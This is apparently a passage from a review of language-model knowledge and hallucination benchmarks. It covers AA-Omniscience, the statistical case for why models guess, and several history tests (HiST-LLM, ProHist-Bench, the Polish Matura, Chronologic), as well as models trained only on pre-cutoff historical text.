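Someone who asks a model an ordinary question about contract law is much less likely to get a wrong answer than these scores suggest, because the agent selected questions that were difficult for models and version 1.1 removed more of the easy ones. The scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a lawyer or nurse would get a false answer at work. Jackson and colleagues report no scores for human experts, so the models can't be compared with a specialist working from memory.

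Selecting for difficulty may also distort the comparison between models. If the researchers drop questions because particular models answered them correctly, those models will get a larger share of the remaining questions wrong, which puts them at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in the filtering.

GPT-5 might instead have had an advantage, since the questions may suit models from the family that wrote them. Its score of −10 does not suggest a large benefit, but the researchers would need questions from other models to measure the effect. They propose using several models in a future version.

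The questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Each question must also have a single short answer, which excludes much of what specialists argue about. A historian might ask why a dynasty fell, or how far to trust the only chronicle that describes it, and neither question can be marked by checking for a name or date. A high score in humanities therefore shows that a model can recall published facts, but gives little indication of whether it can weigh disputed evidence.

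A model that never answers scores zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025, ahead of GPT-5. But even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, and zero is now far below the leading scores. A model can still easily lower its hallucination rate by abstaining. On the last leaderboard for the original questions, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge.

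Differences in score on AA-Omniscience may partly reflect how models interpret the instruction to abstain. Under the benchmark's marking, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The only guidance in the instruction is that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model that abstains unless it is 90% sure follows it reasonably well but scores lower than it could.

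### Why models guess

GPT-5 answered almost half of all the questions wrongly, even though it was explicitly invited to abstain. In a smaller example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They explain such errors in two stages. The first is initial training, before developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. Their proof that this training creates a pressure towards errors compares producing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a list of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half of them plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can sort this list if a statement counts as true whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a certain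 threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of true statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is about 1/364, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The researchers argue that δ is also small after initial training. If a birthday was missing from the training data, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, with an error rate near one half, so the error rate in producing such birthdays must be close to 100%.

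This gives a rough way to predict errors from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from initial training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because when many facts turn up only once in a large sample, many others probably don't turn up at all. Specialised fields are full of facts this rare. A model could avoid hallucinating by always outputting "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text.

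In the second stage, developers could train models not to guess, but benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers give them little reason to. Suppose two models can each answer the same 58 questions out of 100. On the other 42, one abstains and the other guesses, getting a tenth of them right. The model that guesses scores about 62 to the other's 58 under ordinary marking, but only about 24 to 58 under AA-Omniscience's rule.

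Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few special tests for hallucination will change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they propose changing the main benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has taken a small step towards this by including AA-Omniscience in its overall index, where accuracy on the test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers counts for 5%.

The scores since launch are consistent with the idea that developers can change how often a model guesses without changing how much it knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no more knowledge than Gemini 3 Pro but gave far fewer wrong answers. But the scores don't show what Google changed, so they can't confirm that benchmark incentives caused the earlier guessing.

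### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

A model might guess because it can't internally distinguish familiar facts from invented ones, or because it can but has never learned to express doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training a small model, with 318 million parameters, only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of Chinese writers from antiquity until the early twentieth century. The training texts included histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist scriptures, medical texts and poetry. The model had no further training as an assistant, so no one had taught it to decline questions.

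The researchers wrote three kinds of prompts, 92 of each. The first kind described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi in the Han dynasty. The second described invented events, such as a Tang emperor ordering a campaign against the Arab Empire. The third added an invented detail to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057, which he did, and then presenting the art of flying.

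They measured the model's perplexity on each prompt, which is e raised to the power of the average −log p that training minimises. A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain about each token as if choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures. The complete descriptions of real events appeared at most once in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised them.

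This is evidence that the model had learned which people and events go together, though "recognising" an invented event may be too strong a description. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appeared 40 times in the training data, while the phrase about attacking the Arab Empire never appeared. An unusual combination of words raises perplexity whether or not the statement is true, so a true but obscure event might also raise it.

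The model's output showed no matching doubt. Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 responses to each prompt and counted expressions such as "not known" and "have not heard". These appeared in 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of responses to familiar ones, whereas a useful warning would appear more often for unfamiliar questions. The likely reason is that familiar-looking questions led the model to reproduce a polite formula from Chinese histories, in which ministers often tell the emperor that "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The researchers treat the difference between the two rates as only suggestive because it comes from seven stages of a single training run.

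They then tried seven older English and Japanese models that also had no training as assistants. Perplexity was higher for invented history in all the English models and in the largest Japanese one, but not in the two smaller Japanese models. None of the seven expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. When prompted with "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest English model, GPT-2 XL, continued with "6.6 billion people".

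All eight models are tiny by current standards, and counting set phrases can miss doubt that a model expresses in other words. Some of the prompts also state the invented event as a fact, and a model trained only to continue text is unlikely to contradict it. A chronicle that has just reported the art of flying would naturally go on to describe the emperor's delight, as the model's continuation did. Even so, the experiment supports the view that a model can carry a signal that something is unfamiliar without expressing doubt in its text, and that saying "I don't know" when appropriate takes separate training.

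People who use a model may copy its certainty. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave participants deliberately wrong AI advice. In one, the share of participants who declined to answer fell from 44% to 3% when the advice was available. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy fell.

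## Two tests of historical knowledge: the Seshat databank and the Chinese imperial examination

AA-Omniscience contains only factual questions with one short answer. Historians also work on questions where the evidence is thin, such as whether a kingdom that left few documents had professional judges. HiST-LLM, a benchmark from 2024, has about 36,000 questions on more than 600 past societies, many of them of this kind. ProHist-Bench, from 2026, covers a single institution in depth, the examinations that Chinese dynasties used for over 1,300 years to choose officials. Models must give written answers, which are marked by rubric.

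### How Seshat records what a society had

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from the Seshat Global History Databank, which has collected data on past societies since 2011. Most of the data concern farming societies between about 4000 BC and AD 1850. The Seshat team chose 35 areas of the world, including Crete, Upper Egypt and the Ghanaian coast, and listed variables to record, such as whether a society had writing.

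Research assistants, supervised by established scholars, then read the literature on each society that had occupied one of these areas and gave each variable a value. They wrote a paragraph explaining each decision and cited at least one source. For some variables, outside experts checked the entries and sent corrections, often over several rounds.

Each entry in the benchmark has one of four values. *Present* and *absent* mean that the evidence points directly to the answer. *Inferred present* and *inferred absent* mean that direct evidence is sparse or missing, but indirect evidence favours one answer. For example, if excavators have found iron arrowheads but no iron swords in a kingdom whose neighbours all had both, a research assistant might record iron swords as inferred present.

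A correct answer depends on how good the evidence is as well as on what historians believe. A general history of this kingdom might mention its swordsmen without adding that no swords have been found. Absences are also hard to learn from text, because scholars seldom list what a society lacked. Whether evidence counts as sparse but direct, or as indirect, is partly a matter of judgement, so two careful historians might choose different values for the same entry.

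### A worked example of balanced accuracy

The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, "absent" for 20%, "inferred present" for 16% and "inferred absent" for 17%. Because these shares are uneven, Hauser and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across the four answers. The table shows two imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Present | Absent | Inferred present | Inferred absent | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
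|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "present" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 25% |
| Always knows whether the thing existed, but never answers "inferred" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 50% |

Blind guessing would also get a balanced accuracy of 25%.

The choice of measure also matters for real models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists plain accuracy for the seven models in the study. GPT-3.5 got 44% and Llama 3.1 8B got 39%, both lower than the score for answering "present" every time. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest accuracy, at 53%, but only the third-highest balanced accuracy.

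### What the 2024 models scored

Hauser and colleagues tested the models in August 2024. They told each model to act as a history expert, showed it four sample questions with answers, and asked it to reason before choosing. Balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Maria del Rio-Chanona said in a news item from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where several of the researchers work, that she had expected chatbots to do much better.

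The models struggled with the "inferred" answers, but they were also often wrong about whether a society had something at all. Even GPT-4 Turbo scored below the imaginary model that never uses the "inferred" answers. When the only choices were "present" and "absent", the seven models scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, where chance gives 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's score was 28% of the way from chance to a perfect score with four choices, but only 20% of the way with two.

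GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU. Those questions also have four options, so the format can't explain the gap. Many of them include a source passage that helps with the answer. They also cover events described on thousands of web pages, whereas a Seshat entry may depend on one or two specialist articles. MMLU had been online since 2020, so its questions had plenty of time to enter training data.

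The researchers conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge, but they didn't give the test to any historians. A specialist on Bronze Age Crete might do badly on the questions about Hawaii, and few people could answer well across all 35 areas. The databank combines the knowledge of many experts, so a score of 46% could be higher than any one of them would get from memory.

### Better on the Neolithic than on recent centuries

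GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on societies between 8000 and 6000 BC and 38.7% on those after AD 1500. There are only 349 questions on the earlier period and 6,604 on the later one, but the difference is too large to be chance. This suggests that accuracy doesn't depend only on how much people have written about a subject, since models should then do best on recent European history.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge available about early periods well but struggle with the complexity of later ones. General knowledge probably also answers more of the questions about early societies. Knowing that a village was Neolithic is enough to rule out coins, law courts and iron weapons, whereas by 1500 two neighbouring states might differ in many of their institutions.

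Differences between regions were smaller. Averaged over the seven models, balanced accuracy was 42.1% for Latin America, 38.9% for Europe, 36.5% for sub-Saharan Africa and 35.5% for Oceania. Scores for some individual areas were much lower than these averages. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54.1% on Susiana, in south-western Iran, but 25.2% on the Ghanaian coast, which is no better than guessing.

Gaps in the databank affect these comparisons. Most of its sources are in English, so its entries for Latin America or China may leave out work that local historians know well, and a model that had learned from that work could lose marks for it. Experts had fully reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 entries. In the team's experience, review changes fewer than 5% of entries, so reviewing the other 22,000 would change at most about 1,100, far too few to explain the low scores.

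All seven models are now obsolete, and no one appears to have published results for newer ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning across the sciences, found that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models such as o3 on historical tasks. Results from newer models would be harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since January 2025 and may be in the training data.

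### Four hundred questions on one institution

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* that a test of historical research should go deep into one subject, because historians are specialists. They chose the Chinese imperial examinations (*keju*) and covered eight dynasties. Historians wrote 400 questions from 125 primary sources and scholarly works. They tried using language models to help write the reference answers, but the models misunderstood technical terms and the subjects of sentences in ancient texts, so the historians wrote every sentence themselves.

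| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a term | 90 | What was a *gongshi*? |
| Set out facts | 150 | How did entry inspections under the Qing dynasty prevent cheating? |
| Reason about history | 120 | How have scholars linked the examinations to social change between the Tang and Song dynasties? |
| Write an examination essay | 40 | Answer as a candidate in 1833, in the strict "eight-legged" form |

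Each question has its own rubric, with 27 criteria on average. One question is about the meaning of *zhujuan*, or "vermilion script". Under the Song dynasty, officials sealed the candidate's name on each paper, and clerks then copied the paper in red ink. An answer earns 3 points for explaining that clerks copied the candidate's black-ink original, and another 3 for explaining that the copying was meant to stop examiners from favouring particular candidates.

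Unlike the imaginary Commagene rubric, these rubrics penalise invention. An answer loses 5 points for a made-up source, 5 for misunderstanding a central term and 3 for converting a reign date to the wrong calendar year. The final score is the points earned, minus penalties, divided by the points available. An answer that earns 20 out of 50 points but cites one made-up source scores (20 − 5) / 50, or 30%.

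DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, marked the answers. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks correlated with historians' marks at 0.77, the highest of six models considered for marking. But DeepSeek-R1 also took the test and scored near the top, and the study doesn't check whether it favoured its own answers.

### Low scores, and how much the prompt changed them

The table gives scores on the first three tasks for seven of the 18 models. The last column gives scores when the models were prompted to cover whichever of who, what, when, where, why and how suited the question.

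| Model | Standard prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 28% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Thinking | 27% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 14% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 13% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3% | 5% |

Claude's score doubled although the prompt contained no information about the examinations, so Claude evidently knew much more than it had included in its first answers. Three correct sentences may satisfy someone who asks what *zhujuan* means, but they can't meet the 18 criteria that questions about terms have on average. The scores therefore depend on how thorough a model is by default as well as on how much it knows.

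Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students, who scored 29% working from memory. A score of around 30% is low, but it is about what a trained historian can achieve without books. In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B each scored 34%. Their advantage was largest on factual questions, where Gemini scored 40% and the historians 22%.

Historians scored 61% when they could consult reference works, far above any model, but the models had no similar library. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, and average scores were lower than with the structured prompt. Wikipedia lacks much of the detail that the rubrics require, so this result doesn't show how well a model would do with the 125 works the historians used to write the questions.

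The models trained mainly by Chinese companies did well for their size and cost, and Gemini 3 Pro was the only Western model to match the best of them. A likely reason for the Chinese models' results is that their training data contained more Chinese text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test.

### Where the answers lose marks

The models lost most of their marks by leaving things out. The leading models rarely received penalties, but Gemini 3 Pro met only 26% of the criteria for setting out facts, compared with 47% for defining a concept. Typically, a model gave a correct general definition but left out details such as the name of a punishment or the year an official title changed.

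Models did worst at presenting the views of different scholars. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this, and the best, GLM-4.6, met 23%. This may again be partly because a short request to explain a term doesn't obviously call for a survey of scholarship.

Some mistakes came from mixing up dynasties. For example, the examination held in the capital became known as the *huishi* under the Ming and Qing, and some models treated this as interchangeable with the *shengshi* of the Tang and Song. Models averaged 21% on general questions and 8% on those that historians had labelled hard, which require several steps of reasoning or several sources.

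Scores also varied with the amount of surviving text. The best models scored above 30% on the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties but often much lower on the Liao and Jin, which ruled northern China and left fewer records. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts would predict this pattern.

Models did much better on the examination essays, with Qwen3-Max scoring 87%. The rubrics mostly concern form, such as whether the essay has the required opening sections and is written in the voice of a sage. Real candidates could be disqualified for writing the characters of certain emperors' names, so the rubric deducts 60 points for this. Some models wrote fluent essays but scored zero because they broke a rule like this.

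### Do scores fall because the questions change?

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that scores fall sharply as tests move from contaminated questions to clean ones, from Western history to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. Hutchinson concludes that models recognise patterns well, but that even the leading ones cannot yet reason historically.

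One difficulty with this argument is that benchmarks differ in many ways at once. If a model does worse on a new, global test with open answers than on an old, Western one with multiple choice, the cause could be the test's age, its geographical scope, its answer format, or harder questions. Two further tests help to separate these explanations.

HistBench has 414 questions in 29 ancient and modern languages, many of them based on manuscripts, images or recordings. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces HistBench, criticises HiST-LLM for testing whether a model has historical knowledge rather than whether it can do research. With web search, GPT-4o scored only 18.6% on HistBench, Grok 3 17.6% and DeepSeek-R1 about 15%.

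The other test is the history paper of the *Matura*, Poland's school-leaving examination. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the official papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. These have 112 questions in total, most based on documents, maps or pictures, and each paper ends with an essay. An experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%.

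Three of the tests included GPT-4o. Comparing its scores across them avoids differences between models, though the tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

| Test | Type of answer | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| HiST-LLM | Choice of four | 45% (balanced accuracy) |
| HistBench, with web search | Exact answer or multiple choice | 19% |
| Polish *Matura* | Mostly written answers and an essay | About 86% |

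GPT-4o did far better on the written Polish examination than on HiST-LLM's multiple-choice questions, the opposite of what Hutchinson's comparison would suggest. In studies that use the same questions with and without answer options, models score lower without them, as in the test of chatbots on news questions. But differences in difficulty between history tests can easily outweigh this effect of format.

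Contamination can explain only a small part of the *Matura* scores, unless later updates to GPT-4o included the 2025 paper. The papers and official answers are online, so models may have seen them in training, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, both before students sat the 2025 paper. GPT-4o scored 84% on the 2023 paper and 85% on the 2025 one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90% and 86%.

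**Geography** has some effect, at least for weaker models. Six of the eight did worse on Polish history than on the history of other countries, by between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish. The gap was negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that gaps in national history shrink as models improve, at least at school level, though Poland is hardly outside the West. In HiST-LLM, the 2024 models did slightly better on Latin America than on Europe, so the results don't show a simple Western advantage.

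HistBench fits Hutchinson's account better, because its questions were new, global and difficult. But the researchers screened the questions with language models and designed them to challenge current systems, which lowers scores in the same way as AA-Omniscience's filtering. Many questions also require a model to read old handwriting or translate a little-used language before it can reason about the history. The later version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 18.6% to 28.5% when it was given specialised tools for reading manuscripts, translating and searching academic literature, so some of its failures came from being unable to read the source.

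### Evidence on historical reasoning

ProHist-Bench gives a reason to doubt that reasoning about history is beyond current models. On its reasoning questions, historians working from memory scored 31%, Qwen3-235B scored 34% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 27%. Low scores can't show that models are especially weak at a task without a human comparison, and neither HiST-LLM nor HistBench reports one.

The few questions that models failed on the *Matura* are better evidence for Hutchinson's view. One gave two extracts from a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong in all three attempts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score overall. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the models compared what the extracts described without considering who had written them and in what circumstances. Another question asked which of three documents was the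 oldest. Several models identified the documents correctly but put them in the wrong order. Models also tended to place the right people and ideas in the wrong period, especially in questions about communist Poland.

Seven of the eight models scored close to full marks on their essays, but high marks did not always reflect excellent reasoning. Some topics stated a claim that a good historian would reject or accept only in part, such as that wars with Turkey did most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for the claim in two-thirds of its essays on these topics. Essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the right one.

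## Whether a model can describe the past as people of the time saw it

A model can know a lot about the 1880s and still be unable to write as people did then. An 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model wrote, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word of the model's sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also allows for secondary causes, whereas the textbook names only one cause.

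An anachronism is anything that doesn't belong to its supposed period. It may be a phrase like this, a fact that nobody knew yet, or an opinion that a writer of that background would not have held. The blood flow example comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The benchmark tests how well a model can answer as a particular kind of writer in a particular year, whereas HiST-LLM tests what it knows about past societies.

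### Questions with a writer and a date

The researchers took their questions from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. They avoided famous authors, whom models would have seen quoted online. They also looked for perspectives that a random sample would miss, such as those in books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay and Tokyo. To check whether models had memorised the books, they blanked out obscure names in passages from 16 of them. Four models made 240 attempts to fill the blanks and got none right.

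Each question comes with a short description of the writer or source. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should fit a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who credited Indians themselves. A colonial government report of 1882 credited Macaulay, so an answer crediting him is authentic for the period but wrong here because it doesn't match Basu's view.

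| Type of task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | 359 | Supply a missing clause in a 1910 book on Argentina |
| Writing | 273 | Write what a theosophical magazine of 1903 might have printed about the soul after death |
| Knowledge and inference | 234 | What title did Philip V hold before becoming king of Spain? |

The correct answer to 62 of the knowledge questions is that the model has too little information. One of these is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna according to a 1924 radio handbook, although the antenna did not exist until the 1940s.

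### Marking answers that have no single right version

On 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the authentic one, without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if Claude prefers it or calls a tie.

The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, need to be scored on a scale. Each has at least one authentic answer and three to seven wrong or partly acceptable ones, some taken from other old books and some written by language models. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answers in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings, uses the wins and losses to give each answer a strength. If two answers have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

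In one question, a US Army engineer in 1861 considers whether rifled guns will replace large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. These are the strengths of the answers:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| Authentic passage | +4.33 |
| Second authentic passage | +1.40 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | +1.34 |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| GPT-4o's answer | −1.65 |
| Passage from an 1873 text | −2.33 |
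| Passage from an 1864 text | −3.12 |

GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". In 1861 it was still doubtful that rifled guns would win, so this hint of hindsight probably lowered its score. Under the formula, its answer would beat the second authentic passage about 5% of the time. A final step converts strengths to scores, and on this scale GPT-4o got 16%, with the average authentic answer fixed at 90%.

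Six people also ranked 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other on 67% of the pairs and with the automatic ranking on 69%, so the automatic ranking is about as reliable as one human reader, though readers often disagree. Small differences in score mean little, because if one model scores 10 points higher than another on writing, a reader comparing their answers to a random question would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer only about 55% of the time.

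The researchers also trained a small model to estimate when a passage was written, so that they could measure how far an answer's style is from its target date.

### Good at filling gaps, weaker at writing

The table omits Claude models, which Underwood and colleagues did not test because Claude was the judge.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge | Average style error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
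| GPT-4o | 35% | 26% | 65% | 79 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 44% | 69% | 28 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1, further trained on period texts | 39% | 54% | 63% | 3 years too modern |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 93% | 2 years too old |
| GPT-5.4, with the wrong descriptions | 84% | 54% | 86% | 4 years too old |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86% | 61% | 98% | 15 years too modern |
| GPT-5.6 | 91% | 72% | 92% | 7 years too modern |
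| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 71% | 96% | 4 years too modern |

Writing scores rose from 26% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to about 72% for the leading models of 2026. Part of the remaining gap between writing and knowledge scores comes from the scale, on which even authentic writing averages 90%. The rest often comes from caricature, such as putting "thee" and "thou" into novels where no character would have said them, or making female characters exaggeratedly pious.

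Models can often recognise these failures. When shown their own low-scoring answers beside authentic ones, reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71–84% of the time. A model that checked and rewrote its drafts might therefore do better, though the study didn't test this.

Underwood and colleagues don't break the scores down by decade. About two-thirds of the questions concern 1881–1930, so the totals are weaker evidence of how well models handle the earlier years.

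### Changing the prompt or the training

To test whether models use the descriptions, the researchers shuffled them so that GPT-5.4 received each question with the wrong writer and date. Its writing score fell by 14 points, and its other two scores fell by 6 or 7. To get a period answer, it therefore helps to specify the writer's nationality, occupation and date rather than ask what "Victorians" thought.

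The researchers gave GPT-4.1 further training on 340 questions and answers from 160 period books. This nearly eliminated the error in dating and raised the writing score by 10 points, but the model became much worse at filling gaps. In an earlier study, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three of the same researchers found that a model given further training could fool an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might need a model trained on period prose from the start.

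### Training only on old text

The outcome of the First World War can't influence a model's answer about 1912 if the model has never read about the war. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch only on text from before a cutoff year.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English |
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English |
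| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese, from 12,262 books |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same for Polish, with 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

Digitised old books can contain text added after publication, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, for which about 98% of the text came from Harvard's digitised library books. The researchers removed these later additions. They also had to teach the model to answer questions without using modern answers as examples, so they accepted an example answer only if all its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913 or in a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

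In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) used a program to find and remove documents containing anachronistic sequences of words. They used material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias to teach talkie-1930 to converse. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it, which brought back some modern influence. An earlier version answered in listicles after similar training.

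Chinese texts were harder to date, because the open collections don't show when they were written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection contained twentieth-century works but very little from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars.

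### Looking for leaks

One way to test a model's cutoff is to measure how low a probability it assigns to descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated the average −log p, the same measure used in training, in bits. A higher value means the description is less probable under the model. For the historical models, the average rose around the cutoff and stayed higher, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat.

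They also asked the models to explain events and give their years. TypewriterLM's best version got 6.2% of events before its cutoff fully right and 0.1% of later ones. The figures for talkie-1930 were 34.5% and 0.0%. But a model that can recall so few events from its own period might also fail to recall later ones that were in its training text. Levine and colleagues report that talkie-1930 can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so a score of 0.0% doesn't mean that its training text contained no later material.

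Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The library's records gave the year each series began, so volumes published much later passed the filter.

Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on a history of the Qing compiled between 1914 and 1927. For events up to 1820, the model needed 0.96 times as many bits per character as Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. For events after 1840, this ratio was 1.33, which is 1.38 times higher. Among modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about the same for both periods.

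The increase was gradual and began well before the intended cutoff. Lüshi-1840 needed 0.88 times as many bits as Qwen2.5-7B for events of the 1770s, 1.04 times as many for the 1820s and 1.31 times as many for the 1850s. The court chronicles that dominate the Qing part of the training text end in 1820, which helps explain why the model was already doing worse on events before 1840. In smaller models, adding later court records and 113 books from 1841–1911 cut the factor from 1.33 to 1.16, although these additions enlarged the training text by only 2.7%. The test therefore measures which sources a model was trained on, and is only an indirect measure of where its knowledge stops.

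It also misses small leaks. Liu searched for later text using signs that the cleaning hadn't used, and found at least four books probably written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed them.

### What the cutoff costs

Much less text survives from before 1931 than exists on the web, and models trained on this older text are weak for their size. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 48.8%. Luo and colleagues found that talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, over eight times as many, scored only slightly higher, at 49.8%. TypewriterLM scored 36.1%.

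Part of this gap comes from the test's modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in an older style and setting, talkie-1930 scored 52.3% and GPT-2 XL 41.2%. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, still scored higher, at 54.0%.

Bad transcription also makes training less effective. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from standard scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%.

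In return, the models are better at estimating what was probable in period writing. For models whose probabilities researchers can inspect, Chronologic also tests whether the authentic answer gets the highest probability of the options. On gap-filling questions, it did so 40% of the time with talkie-1930, and 18% with a model of the same design and amount of computation that was trained on the web. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger modern model, was 11%, probably because it gave modern phrasing in the wrong answers a higher probability.

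Lüshi-1840 has a similar advantage with courtesy names, the additional names that educated Chinese people used. For people who died before 1800, it picked the correct name from four options 82% of the time, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is seven times its size.

However, when talkie-1930 had to write its own answers for Chronologic, it scored 33% on writing and 6% on filling gaps. Its style was also 13 years too modern on average, a larger error than GPT-6 Astra's.

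A training cutoff doesn't place a model in one year, either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie-1930 for its makers, describes asking the model 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. In one response, James Buchanan was president and Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him.

### Reading old weather reports

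Researchers who use models to read historical documents face a related problem, because a model's expectations can distort its reading of them. Climate historians turn descriptions of weather into a monthly temperature index from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 quotations dated 1500–2000, most of them in German, and compared the models' estimates with the established index. The table shows the average error for three of the models. Positive numbers mean the estimates were too warm.

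| Period | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
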